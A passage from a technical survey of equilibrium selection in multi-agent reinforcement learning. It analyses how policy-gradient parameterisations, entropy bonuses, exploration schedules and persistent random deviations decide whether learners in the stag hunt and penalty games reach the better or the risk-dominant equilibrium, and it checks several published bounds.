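(3p₁ − 2)/(p₁(1 − p₁)) dp₁ = (3p₂ − 2)/(p₂(1 − p₂)) dp₂.

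Each side integrates to −ln[p²(1 − p)], so the ratio of p₁²(1 − p₁) to p₂²(1 − p₂) stays constant throughout learning. The boundary between the basins passes through the mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 2/3), where the ratio is 1. On the boundary, therefore,

p₁²(1 − p₁) = p₂²(1 − p₂).

One solution is p₁ = p₂, the path along which the agents leave the mixed equilibrium. The other is the boundary itself:

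p₂ = ½(1 − p₁ + √(1 + 2p₁ − 3p₁²)).

The area above this curve is (18 − 2√3π)/27, or 26.4% of the square.

The plain policy gradient for a softmax policy has a further factor. Its gradient with respect to θ is p₁(1 − p₁)(3p₂ − 2), and turning the change in θ into a change in p multiplies it by p₁(1 − p₁) again. The same separation of variables now shows that the two agents have equal values of

2/p + 1/(1 − p) + ln((1 − p)/p)

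on the boundary. This equation has no simple solution, but numerical integration puts the basin of the better equilibrium at about 29.8%.

| What the agent adjusts | Speed at which p changes | Basin of the better equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| The probability p | 3q − 2 | 22.2% |
| The score θ, in replicator form | p(1 − p)(3q − 2) | 26.4% |
| The score θ, by plain gradient | p²(1 − p)²(3q − 2) | 29.8% |

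The game and the signs of the gradients are the same in all three rows. The outcome differs only when the agents start on opposite sides of the tipping point, because it then depends on which one crosses first. Suppose agent 1 starts at 0.3 and agent 2 at 0.98. If they adjust probabilities directly, agent 2 falls faster than agent 1 rises, and both end up hunting hare. Under the replicator equation, agent 2 hardly moves because it starts so close to 1, and agent 1 has time to pass 2/3. Slow movement near 0 and 1 favours the stag on balance because the tipping point is closer to 1. An agent above the tipping point is never far from 1, so it tends to fall slowly, while an agent below it is often in the middle of the range, where policies change quickly.

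Shcherbinin and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient from 441 evenly spaced starting points in a stag hunt and reached the better equilibrium from 27.0% of them. Runs with 100 and 80 random seeds reached it 27% and 31% of the time, with 95% confidence intervals nearly 20 percentage points wide. These samples were too small to distinguish the three rows of the table.

All these percentages assume that every starting point in the square is equally likely, including those where the agents are almost certain to hunt the stag. The third premise rules out such starts. If both agents start with a probability of hunting the stag below 2/3, exact gradients lead them to the hare under all three parameterisations. Training usually begins with near-random policies, for which the predicted failure rate is 100% rather than 70% to 78%.

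### The function that both agents climb

The stag hunt has a potential function, a single function whose slope in each agent's direction matches that agent's own gradient. For this game it is

P = p₁p₂ + 2(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Its derivative with respect to p₁ is p₂ − 2(1 − p₂), which is 3p₂ − 2 again. Although neither agent computes P, their updates increase it together. P equals 1 when both hunt the stag and 2 when both hunt hares, so its higher peak is at the worse equilibrium. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) shows that in all symmetric coordination games with two actions, the potential is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium has higher payoffs. The paper also gives a test for risk dominance that works when the two agents have different payoffs. The equilibrium in the second action is risk-dominant exactly when the agents' probabilities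 of the first action at the mixed equilibrium add up to more than 1. In the stag hunt they add up to 4/3, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The agents therefore learn exactly as they would in a common-reward game that gives 1 for (A, A), 2 for (B, B) and 0 otherwise. In that game, settling on (B, B) would be a success. The stag hunt differs only in giving each agent an extra 3 whenever its partner hunts the stag, regardless of the agent's own action. These 3 points make the stag equilibrium the better one, but an agent cannot obtain them by changing its own action, so they don't affect its gradient. Gradient learners thus have no information about which equilibrium gives the higher reward.

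Panageas and Piliouras use the same reduction, which is why some of their conclusions sound optimistic. They consider common-reward games that give a reward of 1 for one coordinated outcome and w for the other, and they average the final reward over all starting points. In these games, the best reward is at most about 1.21 times the average, although the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. The equilibrium with the higher reward also has the larger basin. With the stag hunt's real payoffs, the same basins give an average reward of 2.53 per agent, and the best reward is 1.58 times that.

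### How the chance of success falls as the risk rises

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, derived a limit on how often policy gradient can find the better equilibrium. In their stag hunt, two stag hunters earn a each, a lone hare hunter earns b, two hare hunters earn d each, and a lone stag hunter earns c, with a > b ≥ d > c. They write

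a − b = ε(d − c), with 0 < ε < 1.

(This ε has nothing to do with exploration.) Here a − b and d − c are the deviation losses at the stag and hare equilibria. A small ε therefore means that an agent risks a lot by hunting the stag for a small gain, and any ε below 1 makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random and the agents adjust them directly, the probability of reaching the stag is at most

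(2ε + ε²)/(1 + ε)².

The proof uses only the tipping point, which is now 1/(1 + ε). If both agents start below it, both gradients are negative and the agents do not learn to hunt stag. The probability that both start below it is 1/(1 + ε)², so the probability that they learn to hunt stag is at most 1 − 1/(1 + ε)².

Starting with one agent above the tipping point is necessary but not sufficient for reaching the stag, so the true probability is lower. A remark in the proof that both agents must start out moving toward the stag is too strong. In the original stag hunt, agents that start at 1 and 0.4 reach the stag even though the first agent initially moves away from it. The bound still holds because it relies only on the weaker condition that one agent starts above the tipping point.

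Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, consider the same game with the same uniform starts, but state that the probability equals ε²/(1 + ε)². This is the probability that both agents start above the tipping point. In that case they certainly reach the stag, but they also reach it from some mixed starts, so the formula gives a lower bound and not the exact value. The triangle argument supplies the exact value for agents that adjust their probabilities directly. The dividing line is p₁ + p₂ = 2/(1 + ε), and the area above it is

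2ε²/(1 + ε)²,

twice what Liu and Fang state.

In the original stag hunt, where ε is 1/2, the lower bound is 11%, the exact value is 22% and the upper bound is 56%. Both bounds also hold for the two softmax calculations, because they depend only on the signs of the gradients, not on how fast the agents move.

The gap between the upper bound and the exact value widens as the stag becomes riskier. Tang and colleagues kept a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 and lowered the lone stag hunter's payoff c from −5 to −100. The formulas give the following values for their four games:

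| Lone stag hunter's payoff | Tipping point | Lower bound | Exact value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 0.21% | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 0.037% | 0.074% | 3.8% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 0.010% | 0.019% | 2.0% |

Tang and colleagues concluded from their bound that the number of random restarts needed to find the stag grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Calculated from the exact area, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε². With a payoff of −100, one success takes about 5,200 restarts on average, while the bound alone would suggest about 51.

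Tang and colleagues also ran experiments on these games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. With ten random seeds per game, PPO agents rarely learned to hunt the stag, and they did so less often as the lone hunter's payoff fell. In a version that repeats the game for ten rounds, with a payoff of −50, the two agents' rewards ended at a total of 20, the amount they earn by hunting hares in every round. These 2021 results follow the trend the theory predicts, but ten seeds are too few to test percentages this small. A PPO policy that starts out nearly random is also far below all four tipping points, so its occasional successes probably come from noise in the updates rather than a lucky starting policy. As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose training on randomly altered rewards, which works by moving the tipping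 point.

### What local convergence theorems leave open

Much of the theory of multi-agent policy gradients concerns what happens near an equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved some of the broadest such results in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, which covers games with any number of agents and many states. They call an equilibrium stable if the agents' gradients, taken together, point toward it from every nearby joint policy. Agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by using small enough steps. If the equilibrium involves no randomisation, a small change to the algorithm makes the agents reach it exactly after a finite number of updates, even with noisy gradients.

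Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare, meet these conditions. The theorem therefore guarantees that agents close to either equilibrium will reach it, but gives no reason to expect one over the other.

When the agents adjust their probabilities directly with exact gradients, the stability condition holds within a distance of √2/3, or about 0.47, of the stag equilibrium and within twice that distance of the hare equilibrium. These guaranteed regions are quarter-circles that cover 17% and 70% of the square. The remaining 13% also leads to one equilibrium or the other, but an argument based on distance to the equilibrium does not show which.

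Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why the result has to be local. First, a game can have several equilibria, and learning can also settle into cycles that are not equilibria. Second, sampling is noisy, so however close the agents start to an equilibrium, an unlucky series of samples can drive them out of its basin, possibly permanently.

Noise can also work in the opposite direction and carry agents out of the hare's basin. REINFORCE, the simplest method for estimating policy gradients from samples, raises the probability of the action just taken by ηr/p, where r is the reward and p the action's current probability. Suppose both agents start at 0.5 with η = 0.05. With probability 1/4, both hunt the stag in the first round and receive 4, which moves each of them to

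0.5 + 0.05 · 4/0.5 = 0.9.

That single round moves them well into the stag's basin, even though the exact gradient pointed toward the hare. With a learning rate ten times smaller, they would move only to 0.54, and the exact gradient would soon pull them back. The small steps that make local convergence reliable also make escape from the wrong basin unlikely.

In the stag hunt, learning converges because the potential function rules out cycles and the two basins fill the whole square except the line between them. The only open question is which of the two equilibria it reaches. To study this, Shcherbinin and colleagues propose measuring the probability that an algorithm has entered the basin of a desired equilibrium after a fixed number of updates. They use this measure to test methods that anticipate the partner's learning.

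### A learning rule that reverses the result

Risk dominance depends only on the payoffs, while an equilibrium's basin also depends on the learning rule. So far, the equilibrium with the larger basin has always been the risk-dominant one, and Panageas and Piliouras describe risk dominance as having the largest basin. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin if agents learn from expected payoffs at equal rates, because risk dominance and basin size then both depend on whether the tipping point is above or below 1/2.

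Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, study a rule for which they come apart. Their stag hunt pays 5 to each of two stag hunters, 0 to a lone stag hunter, and 3 to anyone who hunts a hare. The agents still follow the replicator equation, but they score actions differently. An ordinary learner multiplies each payoff by the probability of the partner's action. Here, the agent multiplies it by the logarithm of that probability. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, the scores are

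stag: 5 ln q

hare: 3 ln q + 3 ln(1 − q).

The idea comes from Bayesian inference. Each action represents a hypothesis about the partner, and its payoffs are treated as the counts that hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis for stag predicts five stag hunts, and the one for hare predicts three stag hunts and three hare hunts. The score is the log-likelihood of those predictions, up to a constant.

With expected payoffs, the stag is better when 5q exceeds 3, so the tipping point is 0.60. With logarithmic scores, it is where

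q² = (1 − q)³,

or about 0.43. The change moves the tipping point past 1/2, and the stag's basin now covers more than half of the square. The hare equilibrium remains risk-dominant, because leaving it costs 3 and leaving the stag equilibrium costs 2, exactly as before.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the claim about the basins by looking at the diagonal where the two agents' probabilities of hunting the stag add to 1. With expected payoffs, every path that meets this diagonal crosses it toward the hare. With logarithmic scores, every such path crosses toward the stag, so the whole triangle on the stag's side belongs to the stag's basin.

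The example removes the second premise and keeps the third and fourth. Both agents can start at 0.5, and each agent's change still reinforces the other's. But when the partner is at 0.5, stag now has an advantage of 0.69 instead of a disadvantage of 0.5, so the same feedback loop leads to the better equilibrium. In the stag hunt from earlier in this section, the logarithmic rule moves the tipping point from 0.67 to 0.38, with the same effect. A random start and mutual reinforcement therefore lead to the worse equilibrium when the agents score their actions by expected payoff, but not by themselves.

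This does not make logarithmic scoring a good way to train agents, because the model describes a single agent that plans by simulating its partner, not two agents that learn from rewards. The rule also has a serious defect. Agents that follow it abandon an action that has the higher payoff whatever the partner does. This produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also mutual defection in games where cooperation is better for everyone in every case. The same defect favors the stag. A high payoff against an unlikely partner action counts against an action, so the hare's guaranteed 3 counts against hunting the hare when the partner probably hunts the stag.

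The reversal also depends on the constant omitted from the scores. A full likelihood for counts includes a term for the number of orders in which the predicted events could occur. Five stag hunts have one possible order and three of each kind have 20, so including the term adds ln 20 to the hare's score. The tipping point then rises from 0.43 to about 0.71, higher than with expected payoffs, and the hare regains the larger basin. Adding 1 to every payoff, which makes no difference to an ordinary learner, would move the tipping point again, to about 0.65.

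## What entropy bonuses and fading exploration do to the outcome

According to the fifth premise, exploration fades before anything can reverse the agents' early preference. Whether exploring more, or for longer, would help depends on the game. In the penalty game, more exploration can lead agents away from the worse equilibrium. In the stag hunt, it does not help agents find the better equilibrium and makes that equilibrium harder to keep.

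### From an entropy bonus to an equilibrium

An agent with an entropy bonus maximises its expected return plus the temperature T times the entropy of its policy. Suppose it has two actions, which earn r_A and r_B on average, and plays A with probability p. Its objective is

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − T[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives r_A − r_B = T ln(p/(1 − p)), and therefore

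p = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/T)).

With more than two actions, the probability of each is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the action's average payoff and T is the temperature. At a very high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a temperature near zero it almost always plays its best action. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing T by ten, so whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the payoffs. A temperature of 4 is very high for the stag hunt but moderate for the penalty game, where a mistake can lower the payoff by 110.

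If every agent responds to its partners in this way, a joint policy that these responses leave unchanged is a quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the idea to model people who usually, but not always, choose the better option, and proved that such an equilibrium exists. The formula above is the paper's "logit" version. Economists have also derived it by assuming that players incur an entropy-based penalty for controlling their choices precisely (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022, *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*).

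### Cooling the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, A (the stag) has an advantage of 3q − 2 when the partner plays it with probability q. Two agents with the same temperature must hunt the stag equally often in equilibrium. If agent 1 did so more often than agent 2, then agent 2 would have the more reliable partner and would have to hunt the stag more often than agent 1, which is a contradiction. So both play A with a probability q that solves

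q = 1/(1 + e^(−(3q − 2)/T)).

Solving this numerically gives the following stable equilibria:

| Temperature | q near the hare equilibrium | q near the stag equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | none |
| 0.32 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.94 |

An equilibrium in which the agents usually hunt the stag exists only when the temperature T is below about 0.32. If T starts high and falls slowly enough for the agents to stay near equilibrium, they hunt the stag 47% of the time at T = 5, 20% at T = 1, and about 0.2% by the time the better equilibrium appears.

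The better equilibrium appears together with an unstable one, which acts as a tipping point. At T = 0.3 this tipping point is at 0.815, and it falls toward 2/3 as the temperature approaches zero. Mathematicians call the sudden appearance of such a pair a fold. Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, proved that in games with two players and two choices each, the logit equilibria undergo no catastrophes more complicated than folds and cusps. (A cusp is a point where two lines of folds meet.)

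Cooling faster does not help either. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, describe learning with an entropy bonus in terms of log-odds. If z = ln(p/(1 − p)) measures an agent's preference for the stag, then in this game

dz/dt = (3q − 2) − Tz.

When an agent plays A exactly half the time, z = 0 and the temperature has no effect on its next move. If its partner plays A half the time or less, 3q − 2 is at most −0.5, so the agent moves toward the hare. Two agents that both start at or below one half could therefore cross it only through sampling noise, whatever the cooling schedule.

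The term −Tz also makes old preferences fade. Geng and colleagues show that this happens over a time of about 1/T, so an agent keeps a strong preference only if the payoffs continue to support it. If both agents already hunt the stag 90% of the time, the stag's advantage is 0.7 and z is about 2.2. At T = 0.3 their preference still grows slightly, because 0.7 is more than 0.3 × 2.2. At T = 1 it shrinks, and the agents lose an equilibrium they had already found.

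Epsilon-greedy agents can tolerate more randomness, keeping the stag equilibrium as long as each plays A more than two-thirds of the time, whereas agents with an entropy bonus lose it while still playing A 88% of the time. An entropy bonus makes agents randomise more when the gap between payoffs is smaller. If one agent plays A slightly less often, A's advantage shrinks, so the other agent randomises more, and the advantage shrinks further.

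### The branch that starts from random play

In the stag hunt, slowly cooled agents follow a path of equilibria that game theorists had already used for equilibrium selection. This connected path, called the principal branch, starts at infinite temperature, where the only equilibrium is uniform play. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games, following it as the temperature falls to zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The game theory software package Gambit includes a program that traces this branch, so readers can recompute the left-hand column of the table.

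Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, concluded that in games with two players and two actions each, the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. The stag hunt shows why this holds for symmetric games. In a quantal response equilibrium, q can exceed 1/2 only if A is the better action, which requires q to exceed 2/3. No equilibrium lies between 1/2 and 2/3, so q must decrease along a continuous path that starts at 1/2.

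In asymmetric games, the branch does not always lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) showed in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*. For a related bonus, the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities, they show that if the agents get nothing unless their actions match, the branch leads to the equilibrium where the square roots of the agents' payoffs have the larger sum. Suppose one equilibrium gives the two agents 9 and 1, and the other gives each of them 3.5. The second is risk-dominant, because 3.5 × 3.5 is more than 9 × 1. But the square roots add up to 4 for the first and about 3.74 for the second, so the branch leads to the first.

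*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) extends this rule to any number of actions. It also covers games with more than two players, where the square-root rule can fail. In all these games, if one coordinated outcome gives every agent more than any other does, the branch leads to it. Starting from random play helps here because failing to coordinate always gives a payoff of zero. Every action therefore carries the same risk, so the action with the highest payoff for coordinating also has the highest average payoff against a random partner, and the first premise is false. The proof relies on the logarithmic bonus and does not carry over to the entropy bonus.

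### Smooth Q-learning

The principal branch is a path of equilibria, and learners may not follow it. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras analyse an idealised Q-learner that chooses actions with the softmax formula above. It plays many rounds between changes of policy, so its action values are accurate averages. In the limit of small steps, the probability x_i of action i changes according to

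(dx_i/dt)/x_i = (r_i − r̄) − T(ln x_i − Σ_j x_j ln x_j),

where r_i is the action's average payoff and r̄ is the policy's. The first bracket is the replicator equation. The second raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. If every action has a positive probability, the two forces balance exactly at the quantal response equilibria.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that these learners converge to quantal response equilibria in every weighted potential game. This is a slightly broader class than games with an ordinary potential function, because each agent's payoff differences need only be proportional to those of the shared function. The agents may also have different temperatures. In the proof, the learners climb the potential plus each agent's temperature times its entropy. For the stag hunt with equal temperatures, that function is

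p₁p₂ + 2(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + T[H(p₁) + H(p₂)],

where H is entropy. Raising the temperature rounds off the function's two peaks, and above about 0.32 only the higher one, on the hare's side, remains.

They also proved that each agent's regret stays below a fixed bound in any game. Regret, which here includes the entropy bonus, is how much more an agent could have earned with the best single policy in hindsight. Agents can have low regret even at a bad equilibrium. Two agents that always hunt hares have no regret, because each would have earned nothing by hunting the stag while the other hunted hares.

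#### Unbounded loss and unbounded gain

A theorem in the same paper shows that the loss from a period of exploration can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters earn 2M each, a lone hare hunter earns 2M − 1, two hare hunters earn 2 each and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. With M = 2, this is the stag hunt in the table above. The tipping point is 2/3 for every M, because increasing M raises both of an agent's payoffs equally when its partner hunts the stag. If both agents start above 2/3 and explore little, they end up with 2M each. If they explore enough at some point and then stop, they end up with 2 each. Their payoffs therefore fall by a factor of M, which can be as large as desired.

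Raising the payoff of a lone stag hunter to 1.5 produces the opposite result. The tipping point falls to 1/3, so the stag equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Agents that start below 1/3 and explore little keep hunting hare and earn 2. After a sufficient burst of exploration, they earn 2M.

Exploration by a single agent can be enough to destroy the stag equilibrium. In the original stag hunt, suppose that agent 2 always plays its best reply and agent 1 slowly raises its temperature. While agent 2 hunts the stag every time, agent 1 does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/T)). When T exceeds 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, this probability falls below 2/3 and agent 2 switches to the hare. Agent 1 then has no reason to return to the stag when its temperature falls again. The equilibrium breaks down at a much higher temperature than when both agents explore, but the loss is just as permanent.

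#### Connected and disconnected equilibria

Whether agents can return to the equilibrium they left depends on the shape of the set of quantal response equilibria across all temperatures. In Leonardos and Piliouras's analysis of games with two agents and two actions, this set has two separate pieces if both agents play the first action with probability above 1/2 at the mixed equilibrium. One piece contains the risk-dominant equilibrium and uniform play, and the other contains the remaining pure equilibrium. Enough exploration moves agents from the second piece to the first, and lowering the temperature afterward cannot move them back.

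If one of the probabilities is above 1/2 and the other below, the set can be connected. The agents may then return to where they started or move to the other equilibrium, depending on how much each explores and when. The paper says the agents' interests are aligned in the disconnected case, but the theorem's condition is about the mixed equilibrium, not which outcome the agents prefer. If agent 1 has the stag hunt's usual payoffs and agent 2 earns 1 instead of 3 for hunting hare alone, both still prefer (A, A). But the probabilities at the mixed equilibrium are now 2/5 and 2/3, so the set can be connected.

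The paper's simulations use two exploration schedules. One starts high and falls steadily to zero. The other starts low, peaks halfway through and then falls to zero. In a stag hunt, both schedules led to the hare equilibrium, even when the agents started close to the stag equilibrium. In a battle of the sexes, where the agents want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria, two runs that differed only in agent 2's schedule ended at different equilibria.

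Results were mixed in larger games. With ten actions per agent and a reward only for matching, an intense burst of exploration led the agents to the best equilibrium, worth 10, from all 100 starting points. A weaker burst left them with an average of 8.56. In a ten-action game with random payoffs, strong exploration led every run to the best outcome. When agent 2 explored less, every run ended at the same slightly worse outcome, even those that started next to the best one. The starting point therefore made no difference to the outcome in either version of the random game, but exploration did not guarantee the best outcome.

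These complications do not arise in purely competitive settings such as the networks of zero-sum games that *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) studies. If every agent explores at a fixed positive temperature, these networks have exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and smooth Q-learners reach it from any starting policy that gives every action a positive probability. Exploration can have lasting effects in coordination games because they have several equilibria at low temperatures.

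### The penalty game at two temperatures

Random play favours the worse equilibrium, (B, B), in the penalty game even more strongly than it favours hunting hare in the stag hunt. But an entropy bonus can still help the agents reach one of the good equilibria, as the following calculation shows.

Suppose both agents play B with probability b, and A and C with probability a each, so that b = 1 − 2a. Then B earns 2b on average, and A and C each earn −100a + 10a = −90a. In a quantal response equilibrium,

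ln(b/a) = (2b + 90a)/T.

At T = 4 the solution is b = 0.833 and a = 0.084. Both agents mostly play the safe action, and nothing so far suggests that they will stop.

Now suppose agent 1 moves one percentage point of probability from C to A. For agent 2, the average payoff of A falls by 1.1 and that of C rises by 1.1. By the softmax formula, each probability changes by about 0.084 × 1.1/4 = 0.023, so agent 2 moves 2.3 percentage points from A to C. This shift is 2.3 times as large as agent 1's, and it gives agent 1 a reason to move further toward A.

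Under Geng and colleagues' general test, an equilibrium with an entropy bonus is stable only if the strongest feedback between the agents' preferences is weaker than the temperature. In the penalty game the strongest feedback is 110a, which is 9.2 at T = 4, so the equilibrium is unstable. In the stag hunt, at the equilibrium near hare, a shift by one agent always changes the partner's best response by less than half as much, so the agents can't escape in this way.

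Agents that leave the unstable equilibrium can settle near (A, C) or (C, A). At T = 4, each agent then plays its action from the good equilibrium about 90% of the time and B about 10%, for an average reward of 8.1. As the temperature falls, the reward rises toward 10.

At T = 0.3, by contrast, the equilibrium near (B, B) has a = 0.001, and a lean by one agent produces a lean only about 0.35 times as large in the other. Small leans therefore die out, and the agents stay at a reward of about 2. The equilibrium that treats A and C alike is unstable between temperatures of about 0.42 and 25, the two points where 110a equals T.

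This escape does not appear on the principal branch. Zhang (2012) proved in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* that in a symmetric game the branch must end at a symmetric Nash equilibrium. In the penalty game, the only such equilibrium is (B, B), worth 2. But real learners are never perfectly symmetric, and over a wide range of temperatures any small difference between them grows and moves them off the branch.

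In the penalty game, all agents share the reward, so the potential function is the reward itself. Its lowest peak is (B, B), and a moderate temperature removes that peak and leaves the two good ones. In the stag hunt, the potential is higher at the hare equilibrium than at the stag equilibrium, so a moderate temperature removes the better equilibrium. Even a high peak can disappear, though, because the entropy term also favours broad peaks over narrow ones. This may explain why the runs in the ten-action game that started near the best outcome lost it.

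These results follow from the game's payoffs and an idealised model of learning, so anyone can recompute them. They do not establish why a particular algorithm succeeded or failed at the penalty game in an experiment, because real algorithms estimate payoffs from samples, take steps of finite size and often limit how far a policy can move in one update.

### When exploration ends

The escape works only if the agents spend long enough at a suitable temperature. At T = 4, a small lean near the symmetric equilibrium grows at a rate of 9.2 − 4 = 5.2 per unit of learning time. A thousandfold increase takes ln(1000)/5.2, or about 1.3 units, which is roughly 1,300 updates at a learning rate of 0.001. If the temperature drops below 0.42 much earlier, the lean may still be too small, and the agents can settle at (B, B).

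The kind of exploration matters as well as its duration. With an entropy bonus, agents play an action less often the more reward it loses them. Once the agents have split at T = 4, each explores B and almost never plays the action that would bring −100. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the size of the loss makes no difference to how often an action is tried. If each agent plays its part of (A, C) 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally between its other two actions, the average reward is −0.9, compared with 8.1 if the whole 10% went to B. The result for an entropy bonus therefore does not transfer directly to the Q-learners in Matignon and colleagues' experiments. Those learners did best on the penalty game when exploration decayed slowly, as the entropy-bonus result would suggest, but a different mechanism may have been responsible.

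*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that all reduce exploration on the same schedule. In its game, between two and ten agents compete for a single prize. An agent that reaches it alone gets 100, a tie among some of the agents gives each a small reward, and a tie among all of them gives nothing. The agents do best collectively by taking turns. Independent Q-learners started with an exploration rate of ε = 0.9 and lowered it linearly, reaching 0.004 three-quarters of the way through training.

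The trained agents took turns worse than agents that acted at random. On the study's main score, where 1 means perfect turn-taking, two learners scored 0.32 and two random agents scored 0.49. With five agents the scores were 0.06 and 0.24, and with ten they were 0.05 and 0.11. In the version where agents remember who won last time, the score rose during early exploration, then declined as ε fell and dropped below the random baseline well before training ended.

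This pattern fits the fifth premise, since the agents lost coordination as they stopped exploring and did not recover it. But the experiment does not show that the exploration schedule caused the loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that, because the agents all reduced exploration together, they may have become stuck in a pattern that none of them could improve by alternating alone. They also offer three other explanations: the reward for giving way comes too late for the learners to connect it with their choice, the agents cannot signal whose turn it is, and each one pursues the prize greedily. The score also measures turn-taking, not reward. Random agents score fairly well because chance spreads the wins around, so some of the decline could come from the loss of randomness. Deterministic play does not have to lower the score, however, because a fixed rotation would score 1.

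### When random play favours cooperation

Geng and colleagues found a clear benefit from exploration in a two-state prisoner's dilemma. In the prosperous state, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. The state stays prosperous if both cooperate. If either defects, they move to a degraded state, where both earn nothing and have a 5% chance of recovery at each step. The agents learn with an actor-critic method, in which one component estimates action values and another adjusts the policy. The discount factor is 0.9, so future rewards matter a good deal.

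With a temperature of 0.5, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection. At 1.5, the defecting equilibrium disappeared, and every starting policy that gave both actions some probability led to cooperation. Raising the temperature further reduced cooperation, because it weakened the preference for cooperating as well as for defecting.

The study's parameters show why this case turns out so differently from the stag hunt. If both agents cooperate with probability x in the prosperous state, the long-run advantage of cooperating over defecting is

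−1 + 2.48x²/(0.72 − 0.62x²).

The −1 is the immediate loss from cooperating, and the second term is the value of keeping the state prosperous. The total is positive when x exceeds about 0.48, so cooperating is slightly better than defecting when both agents choose at random. Exploration moves defectors toward random choice, where they start to gain by cooperating. But if the temperature stays at 5.5, the only equilibrium has both agents cooperating about 51% of the time. They get the full benefit only if exploration later declines.

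In the stag hunt, the tipping point is at 0.67, above one half, so the same push toward random play makes agents that were already hunting the stag switch to the hare. Exploration therefore helps when it moves agents away from a worse equilibrium and the payoffs near random play favour the better one. It can also help when those payoffs don't favour the better equilibrium, if small differences between the agents grow into a better arrangement, as in the penalty game. It does harm when the agents have already found a good equilibrium that near-random play would not lead them back to. The fifth premise is wrong about the cause for agents that start out random in the stag hunt, because on average their updates lead to the hare whether exploration fades early, late or not at all.

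## Which equilibrium survives when exploration never stops

When exploration fades, the agents stay wherever they have settled. If small random deviations continue forever, the agents eventually leave every equilibrium, even a good one, and later return to it. The equilibrium where they first settle can then differ from the one where they spend most of their time over the very long run, even with the same learning rule and the same game.

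### Counting deviations

Suppose agents usually play a best reply to what the others did last, but each deviates with a small probability ε. The agents can then get from any joint action to any other, and the share of time they spend at each approaches a value that does not depend on where they started. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share does not approach zero as ε does.

Two papers use this idea to choose among equilibria. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful strategies spread while random "mutations" continue. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies players who respond to incomplete information about earlier play and occasionally make mistakes. In symmetric coordination games with two actions, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

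Suppose eleven agents play the stag hunt, each against all ten others, and each plays the best reply to the previous round. An agent prefers the stag if at least seven of its ten partners hunted it. When everyone hunts the stag, the group recovers if three agents deviate at once, but if four do, everyone ends up hunting hare. Returning to the stag then takes eight simultaneous deviations. If each agent independently deviates 1% of the time, four or more deviate together about once in 320,000 rounds, and eight or more about once in 60 trillion.

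The count depends on agents having many partners or a long memory. If only two agents interact and each responds to the other's last action, a single deviation can move them out of either equilibrium.

### Log-linear learning in the stag hunt

In Lawrence Blume's log-linear learning, also from 1993, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. At each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action. It chooses by the softmax formula from the previous section with temperature T, but scores each action by what that action would earn against its partners' current actions, not by an average over their policies. The rule therefore drops the second premise.

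In a game with a potential function P, the long-run share of time at each joint action is proportional to e^(P/T). The stag hunt shows why. At both (A, A) and (B, A), the first agent compares 4 for the stag with 3 for the hare when it revises its action, so it picks the stag e^(1/T) times as often as the hare. Moves between the two joint actions therefore balance if the agents spend e^(1/T) times as long at (A, A) as at (B, A), which matches the potential's values of 1 and 0.

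With a potential of 1 at (A, A), 2 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere, the shares are as follows:

| Temperature | Time at (A, A), both stag | Time at (B, B), both hare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Garrido-Merchán obtains the same figures for a stag hunt with different payoffs, because that game's potential is this game's potential minus 2, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the shares.

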